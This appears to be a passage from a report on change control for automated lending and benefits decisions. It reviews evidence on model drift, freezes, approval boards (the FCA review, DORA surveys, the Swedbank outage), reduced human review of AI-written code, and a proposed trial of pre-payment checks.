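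The best-known evidence is old, but it comes from well-designed studies. Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven maintained their discrimination but increasingly overestimated risk as kidney injuries became less common. The random forest and the neural network stayed accurate for more patients than the regression models did, so the type of model affects how quickly it becomes inaccurate.

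Graeme Hickey and colleagues (2013) compared fixed and updated models in *Dynamic Prediction Modeling Approaches for Cardiac Surgery*, using records of more than 270,000 heart operations in England and Wales from 2001 to 2011. They kept one model fixed and updated the others by periodic refitting, refitting on a moving window of recent operations, or continuous adjustment. Deaths fell over the decade, and the fixed model's calibration deteriorated. They concluded that hospitals needed either periodic refitting or continuous adjustment to counteract the deterioration.

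Drift can also be sudden. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Bret Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on earlier intensive care records from a Boston hospital and tested them on later ones. The hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008. The AUC (the ranking measure from the credit study) fell by 0.29 for one type of model that predicted deaths, even though nothing had happened to the patients. When the researchers grouped the raw entries into medical concepts, such as heart rate, it fell by only 0.06.

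The pandemic caused another abrupt change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports the number of alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 24 American hospitals. Daily alerts rose by 43% between the three weeks before the hospitals began cancelling routine surgery and the three weeks after, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

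*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri et al., 2025) examined when to update a model that predicted death within two weeks, using data on 143,049 adults in seven Toronto hospitals. Updating the model whenever monitoring detected a data shift improved its performance during the pandemic. The lending study *PDx*, mentioned earlier, also found that regular updates helped.

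Updating can also make a model worse. If doctors treat the patients whom a model flags, fewer of them die, and the next version, trained on those outcomes, rates such patients as low risk. Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. After one retraining, a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms. In one of the simulations by Feng and colleagues, described earlier, never updating the model worked better than every rule for approving updates.

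Gradual drift is therefore a reason to avoid freezes that last for years, but only a weak reason to avoid an eight-week one. Sudden shifts are the greater danger in a short freeze. A fixed end date does not protect against them, so the lender has to keep monitoring throughout the freeze.

### Security flaws and repeated errors

Drift takes months to do much damage, but an unrepaired security flaw can do it in a day. Attackers can also use AI tools to find flaws, so serving software frozen in December may have a publicly known weakness by Christmas. But repairs carry risk too, and Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, describes system failures caused by some of the repairs for AI-found flaws. A freeze that forbids all repairs avoids such failures but leaves security flaws open. The lender can exempt security updates from the freeze but require that each gives the same outcomes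 on old cases and goes through a short canary stage.

A freeze also preserves every error already in the baseline. A fixed model repeats its error for everyone in the same position, and for the same person each time she applies. Loan officers make mistakes too, but they differ from one another, so an applicant refused by one may be approved by another. If a fault in the model wrongly refuses 1% of the lender's applicants, it affects about 20 people a month, or 120 over a six-month freeze.

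The lender can stop this without changing the model. Once it knows, for example, that the model misreads seasonal workers' income, it can send their applications to a person for the rest of the freeze. The freeze notice should allow changes of this kind because they narrow what the system may decide by itself.

### A rule for lifting a freeze

The lender should decide how a freeze ends before it begins, when nobody is yet defending a particular change. Its notice could name the parts it covers, the exemptions for security updates and for sending cases to people, and the two people who can unlock it. It would also set limits like these, again invented:

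| Measure | Normal | Lift the freeze for a repair at | Stop automatic decisions at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old letters with a changed answer, each morning | 6 of 300 | 14 | 30 |
| Automatic refusals that a reviewer reverses | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Borrowers who miss their first payment, each month | 40 | 55 | 65 |
| Applications with a missing or impossible value | 1% | 3% | 8% |

If 40 missed payments a month is normal, chance alone would produce 55 or more in only one or two months out of a hundred. But first payments fall due weeks after the decision, so the lender also needs the faster measures in the other rows. A named person should check all the measures every working day. Knight's limits failed because they depended on somebody watching a screen, so reaching a value in the last column should trigger an automatic stop.

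When a limit in the third column is reached, only a repair for that problem can go ahead. The other changes stay in the queue, and the repair still goes through shadow running and a canary stage, shortened if necessary.

The freeze should expire on a set date, 25 January in this example. To extend it, the credit committee would have to make a new decision, with reasons and a new end date. Otherwise a freeze can last for months because no one wants to be responsible for the first release after it. When the freeze ends, the backlog goes out in ordinary batches.

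If a lender stops making decisions automatically, its staff have to make them, so it needs to know in advance how many applications they can handle. At 20 minutes each, 100 applications take about 33 hours, which is a day's work for roughly five full-time staff. A lender with two could decide about 40 a day, so it would have to choose which cases go first, such as those with a deadline, and tell the other applicants to expect a delay.

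The reviewers also need practice and access to the documents. HMRC lost a useful check on Child Benefit claims when temporary workers replaced experienced staff, and the same could happen to a lender that calls in untrained people during a failure. Reviewers should decide without seeing the suspect model's score, since people tend to follow a number they are shown. Automatic decisions can resume, at first for a small share of cases, once a repaired version has passed its tests and the measures have stayed within their normal range for a period set in the notice.

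## What the evidence says about effectiveness

Change control takes staff time and delays improvements, so a lender would want to know whether it prevents enough harm to justify both. Good evidence would come from comparing similar decision systems, some with a given practice and some without, and counting the people each system harmed. A lender might measure harm as the number of wrong refusals and loans paid out on false incomes per 1,000 applications. Ideally, researchers would assign the practice at random, because organisations that choose it are probably better run in other ways.

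A fair count of errors also requires checking both sides equally thoroughly. If one lender audits its refusals and finds that 2% were wrong, while a competitor never audits its own and so records no errors, the competitor will appear safer.

Bhadane and colleagues counted faulty actions in 42 scripted cases, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla counted outdated test results in 714 public projects, and Han counted how often models repeated or changed their decisions. None of these studies of AI systems followed real applicants under two procedures. The Child Benefit exercise comes closer to such a comparison because HMRC ran it first with an employment check and then without one, but other parts of the exercise also changed.

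Larger sets of field data exist for ordinary software changes at banks and software companies.

### A million changes at British financial firms

In *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, analysed over a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Of these changes, 1.6% caused an incident, meaning an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. Of the nearly 68,000 changes that firms classed as major, 3.8% caused one. Changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high-severity, but only 7.4% of the incidents that customers could notice.

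One of firms' main safeguards for major changes was the change advisory board, which assesses and authorises proposals. These boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards were effective, and suggested that many act more like schedulers, deciding when each change goes ahead.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether board review prevents failures, since engineers may fix or drop a weak proposal because they know a board will read it. The failure rate of major changes doesn't show this either, because firms send their riskiest changes to the board, and those changes might have failed even more often without review. To find out, a firm would have to let some major changes skip the board and compare them with similar changes that the board reviewed.

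Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, even though firms rush some of the usual checks on them. This seems to conflict with the view that more scrutiny means fewer failures. The FCA suggests that staff may record any new problem under the incident they are already repairing. It also thinks staff may take more care with emergency changes.

The FCA scored the firms on how often their changes caused incidents, how severe and how long those incidents were, and whether customers noticed. Firms with better scores tended to have these characteristics:

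- governance arrangements that had been in place for more than a year
- smaller and more frequent releases
- less outdated technology
- risk management as part of daily project work, not as an occasional exercise
- automated installation of changes

Of the firms that released changes at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated installation and 89% made some use of microservices, a way of building software from small parts that engineers can install separately. This overlap makes it hard to tell which practice helped. Long-standing governance could also be a result of success rather than a cause, because a firm that has just had a run of failures is likely to replace its governance.

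The finding about small releases is also weaker than it appears because splitting work into more changes can lower the incident rate even when the number of incidents rises. Suppose a firm makes 100 large changes and 4 cause incidents, a rate of 4%. If it splits the same work into 400 small changes and 8 cause incidents, the rate falls to 2% but the number of incidents doubles. The FCA's use of severity and duration reduces this problem but does not remove it.

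The main sample was only 23 firms, so a few unusual ones could produce a pattern. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, in which the same people build and run software, had a slightly higher failure rate, but the FCA drew no conclusion because the sample was too small. The same caution should apply to the results that favour a practice. The firms also supplied and classified their own records, and the FCA gives two different figures for incidents from change, just over 13,700 and nearly 20,000.

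For a lender, the review's most important limit is its definition of an incident. A model that wrongly refuses 2% of applicants doesn't interrupt any service, so staff might never log it. The review therefore provides much less evidence about making correct decisions than about keeping systems running.

The review does support the earlier concern about suppliers. Third parties accounted for 18% of incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and changes caused 22% of those third-party incidents. Most firms in the review did not track their suppliers' changes effectively.

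### Outside approval in the DORA surveys

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that Google bought in 2018, runs an annual survey of people who work in software. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) found that people in organisations where a change advisory board or senior manager has to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It also found no evidence of a link between formal approval and fewer failed changes.

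In the book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim also found that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery but not with the share of changes that fail. One sentence in the 2019 report describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. This is probably an error, since it contradicts the rest of the report.

DORA's explanation is that approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often, and larger batches are riskier. Its data supported this explanation. But if approvals lead to riskier batches, they should be associated with more failures overall, and DORA found no link in either direction. Boards may catch some bad changes and cause others by making releases larger, so that the two effects roughly cancel out, but the survey can't test this.

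DORA recommends replacing outside approval with peer review, in which a colleague on the same team checks each change, and with automated tests. The evidence for peer review is indirect. People who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, but this measures whether staff know the procedure, not who does the reviewing. The results for automation are more direct, though still only a correlation:

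| Automated practice | Lowest group | Top group |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of small pieces of code | 57% | 87% |
| Tests of whole features against requirements | 28% | 58% |
| Tests of speed under load | 18% | 28% |
| Installation on live systems | 17% | 69% |

There are several reasons not to apply the result about approval directly to a lender. One is that DORA's best-known measures of performance are how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly the team restores service, and what share of its changes fail. Waiting for a board by definition lengthens the time a change takes to reach users, so an organisation could land in the lowest group because its board is slow, even if all the board's decisions were right.

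DORA also observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so some of the low performers may have had boards because they were already struggling. The answers come from people describing their own workplaces, and an engineer may not know how many changes failed last year.

The harm from a bad change can also be harder to undo in high-stakes decisions than in much commercial software, where an engineer can reverse the change within the hour and users lose little. A lender can reinstall model 4.1 just as fast, but the applicants whom version 4.2 refused may already have borrowed elsewhere. A board that prevents one such release a year might be worth its delays, and DORA's measures wouldn't capture that benefit.

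DORA is also less opposed to committees than its headline result suggests. Its current guidance on change approval still recommends that boards coordinate teams and decide business questions that need senior agreement. This fits the division of work proposed earlier for the lender, where most technical changes never reach the credit committee.

### What later DORA reports add

The current guidance still relies on the 2019 approval result, which dates from before AI wrote much code. Google Cloud has encouraged teams to use DORA's findings as hypotheses for their own experiments, and the approval result isn't strong enough to justify much more than that.

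Later surveys focused on AI. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in software delivery stability. Google Cloud (2025) found that the negative relationship persisted. It argues that AI speeds up development, and that the extra changes cause instability where teams lack strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. This supports those practices, but the evidence again comes from a survey.

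Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) sorts teams into seven profiles, which replaced the earlier groups running from low to elite, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). Readers therefore can't use the new profiles to check whether outside approval still makes a team 2.6 times more likely to be a low performer.

Google has since decided to stop running the annual survey. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, Coelho (2026) discusses the decision with a journalist who covered it. Waydev, a software vendor, reports that the rest of DORA's research programme continues.

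### Swedbank had a procedure and did not follow it

Surveys usually ask whether an organisation has a change procedure, but an organisation that has one may not follow it. In April 2022, Swedbank, Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers, changed a central computer system without following its own procedure. Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, describes the case in *Remark and administrative fine* (2023).

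On 28 April, while the bank was adapting the system to new European Union sanctions against Russia, an employee made a mistake when setting the parameters. The system supported 49 critical services, including online and mobile banking. The fault stopped about 1.7 million deposit transactions, so money seemed to be missing from the accounts of almost 960,000 customers, and about 160,000 of them couldn't make payments.

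The bank's repairs caused further errors, which delayed 2.1 million payments and credited some cash deposits twice. A few customers who spent the extra money were later overdrawn. Swedbank considered the technical faults resolved on 4 May.

Swedbank's procedure required its change advisory board to approve this change because staff were making it outside the usual time window. Staff didn't ask the board, make a formal request, assess the risks or prepare a recovery plan. The supplier that had built the system had expressed doubts about the change, but nobody told it the work was going ahead.

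Swedbank argued that its policies were adequate and its controls normally worked well. Finansinspektionen replied that good procedures are not enough if the bank can't make sure that staff follow them, and fined Swedbank 850 million kronor. The bank has since begun building a control into the system so that staff can't bypass the procedure in the same way.

The case doesn't prove that the board would have prevented the failure. A board that approves nine in ten proposals might well have approved this one, and might not have noticed a wrong parameter. The missing recovery plan is probably stronger evidence for change control. Swedbank thought skipping the procedure most likely slowed its analysis and increased the impact.

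Change control is harder to study when staff don't always follow it. Suppose a procedure halves the failure rate from 4% to 2%, but staff follow it for only 70% of changes. The organisation's overall failure rate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%. A researcher who compares it with an organisation that has no procedure will find a reduction of 35% instead of 50%. Researchers testing whether a practice works therefore have to record how often staff follow it.

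### Twice as many changes with no rise in the share reverted

AI tools have increased the number of code changes that need review. Coelho quotes figures from Anthropic, which accepted an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase at Spotify led the company to review its quality controls, including its testing and its ability to undo changes.

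*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers at one medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The average number of changes proposed per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

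Human review couldn't keep up. The company as a whole was making 3.1 times as many changes, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers:

| Share of changes with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that engineers had to undo, or revert, fell slightly, whereas it might have risen if human review had been preventing many bad changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

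This evidence does not show that human review is unnecessary. Engineers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, and people were examining less of the code. Revert counts also exclude faults that engineers fix another way or that surface a year later. The company labelled the AI-written changes itself, and may have used AI more for safer work.

The number of reverts can also grow while the share of changes reverted holds steady or falls. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer's reverts had risen 1.4-fold and total changes 1.8-fold. A lender that reverts 1% of its changes undoes one a month if it makes 100 and three if it makes 300, so its applicants experience more failures even though the percentage is the same.

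The study wasn't designed to compare human with automated review, because the shift reached all the developers at about the same time. It took place at a single company that had adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on AI spending. The result gives a lender reason to test automated review on low-risk code, but not to let a program approve a new lending threshold.

### Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

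Strict control of aircraft software is often given as one reason flying on an airliner is far safer than it was fifty years ago, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Over the same decades, airlines also got more reliable engines, realistic flight simulators and collision warnings, and investigators published the causes of accidents so that other airlines could learn from them. The Minuteman missile presents the same problem on a smaller scale, because it had simpler fuel as well as configuration management.

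Regulators also apply their rules to every manufacturer, so there are no similar aircraft without change control to compare. Even if there were, accidents are too rare for an easy comparison. Suppose one type of accident happens once in a million flights, and change control halves the rate. Researchers would need about 47 million flights in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard sample-size formula. American nuclear plants present the same problem, because there are far fewer of them than aircraft and their serious accidents are even rarer.

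Accident investigations can trace how a single failure happened. The Knight Capital failure came close to a controlled comparison, because at first only one of the company's eight servers, the one with old code, sent unwanted trades. This is strong evidence that an unapproved version can do great harm, but weaker evidence that audits prevent such harm, because investigators rarely study companies where an audit found the wrong version and no harm followed.

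Some medical AI devices have an authorised change plan and others don't. A useful study would compare patient safety for similar devices with and without a plan over the same years. It could cover at most four years, because Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve these plans only in December 2022. Counting authorised plans would show how popular they are with manufacturers, but not whether they make patients safer.

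Recalls alone would be a misleading measure of harm, because a manufacturer that monitors its device closely will find more faults and may recall it more often than a careless competitor. A plan also lets the manufacturer update a device more often, which creates more chances to introduce a fault and to repair one. Researchers would need to count missed diagnoses and false alarms as well, preferably from hospital records that the manufacturer doesn't control. They would also have to allow for the possibility that the best-organised manufacturers are the ones that apply for a plan.

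### The evidence behind each practice

In this table, field data come from working organisations or real projects, an experiment runs real software under controlled conditions, and a simulation uses invented cases or data. An argument may be based on logic or on the investigation of a single failure.

| Practice | Kind of evidence | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an outside board | Field data | DORA found no link with fewer failed changes, and the boards in the FCA review approved over 90% of major changes |
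| Peer review | Argument, with indirect field data | DORA recommends it, but the share of changes reverted did not rise when human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied |
| Automated tests | Field data | Better-performing teams use more of them |
| Small, frequent releases | Field data | Firms that made them had better scores in the FCA review |
| Staged release | Argument | The CrowdStrike failure reached every customer at once |
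| Checking that staff follow the procedure | Argument | Swedbank and Fujitsu had procedures that staff bypassed |
| Checking the facts again before acting | Simulation, with weak field data | Fewer faulty actions in 42 scripted cases, and the Child Benefit exercise |
| Pinning a model version | Experiment | Han measured how consistent the decisions were, not whether they were right |
| Keeping the old model for replay | Experiment | Han reproduced a credit denial that the newer model would not have made |
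| Listing what each test depends on | Field data | Real projects often had incomplete lists, with unknown harm |
| Comparing an update with every approved version | Simulation | It prevented gradual decline in some simulations and did worse than never updating in another |
| Change plans approved in advance | Argument | The FDA illustrates its advice with hypothetical devices |
| A temporary freeze | Argument | The field data concern the cost of leaving a model unchanged for years |

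A practice supported only by argument may still be sensible. For example, a lender doesn't need a trial to justify comparing hashes on eight servers, which takes seconds. Practices that delay payments or take many hours of staff time need better evidence, because they can also cause harm.

### A trial of checks before payment

Rechecking the facts before payment would be a good practice to test, because it is easy to define and errors are common enough to count. A benefits agency with 12 offices that can't train them all at once could run a stepped-wedge trial, in which it introduces the check in two more offices each month and draws lots to decide the order.

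| Month | Offices that check again | Offices that don't yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 0 |

Without the random order, the keenest and best-run offices would volunteer to go first. The overlap between months keeps the agency from crediting the check with improvements that have another cause. If a supplier's better data reduces errors everywhere in month 4, for example, they will fall in both columns.

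The main measure would be the share of payments that were wrong on the day the agency made or stopped them. Each month, auditors would take a random sample from every office and work out the right answer from the original sources, without knowing whether that office had started the new check. The agency should also measure how many correct payments the check delayed, and for how long, because a check that prevents 20 overpayments but makes 200 families wait a fortnight may not be worth having.

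Suppose 3% of payments are now wrong, and the agency hopes to halve that rate. A simple comparison would need about 1,530 audited payments on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If auditors examine 60 payments per office each month, they will have 1,800 on each side from months 2 to 6 alone. The extra payments allow for some similarity between cases from the same office, but a statistician should use the agency's own records to check whether 60 per office each month is enough.

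Swedbank's experience suggests that the agency should record how often staff in each office carry out the check. The main analysis should still count an office as using the check from its scheduled month, even if staff often skip it, because the agency needs to know what happens when it tells offices to do the check. The agency should also avoid introducing a new model or rule in only some offices during the trial.

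An automated lender that uses software for the checking can run a simpler version. It can randomly assign each approved loan to have the extra check or not, so it doesn't need separate offices. With about 1,300 approvals a month and the same error rates, it would have enough loans in under three months. It should commit in advance to stopping early if the unchecked loans are clearly worse.

Neither version could measure protection against a failure like Swedbank's, which may happen once in many years. An organisation can instead rehearse for such failures by planting a harmless wrong version on one test server, or submitting a change without the required approval, and recording whether anyone notices and how long it takes.
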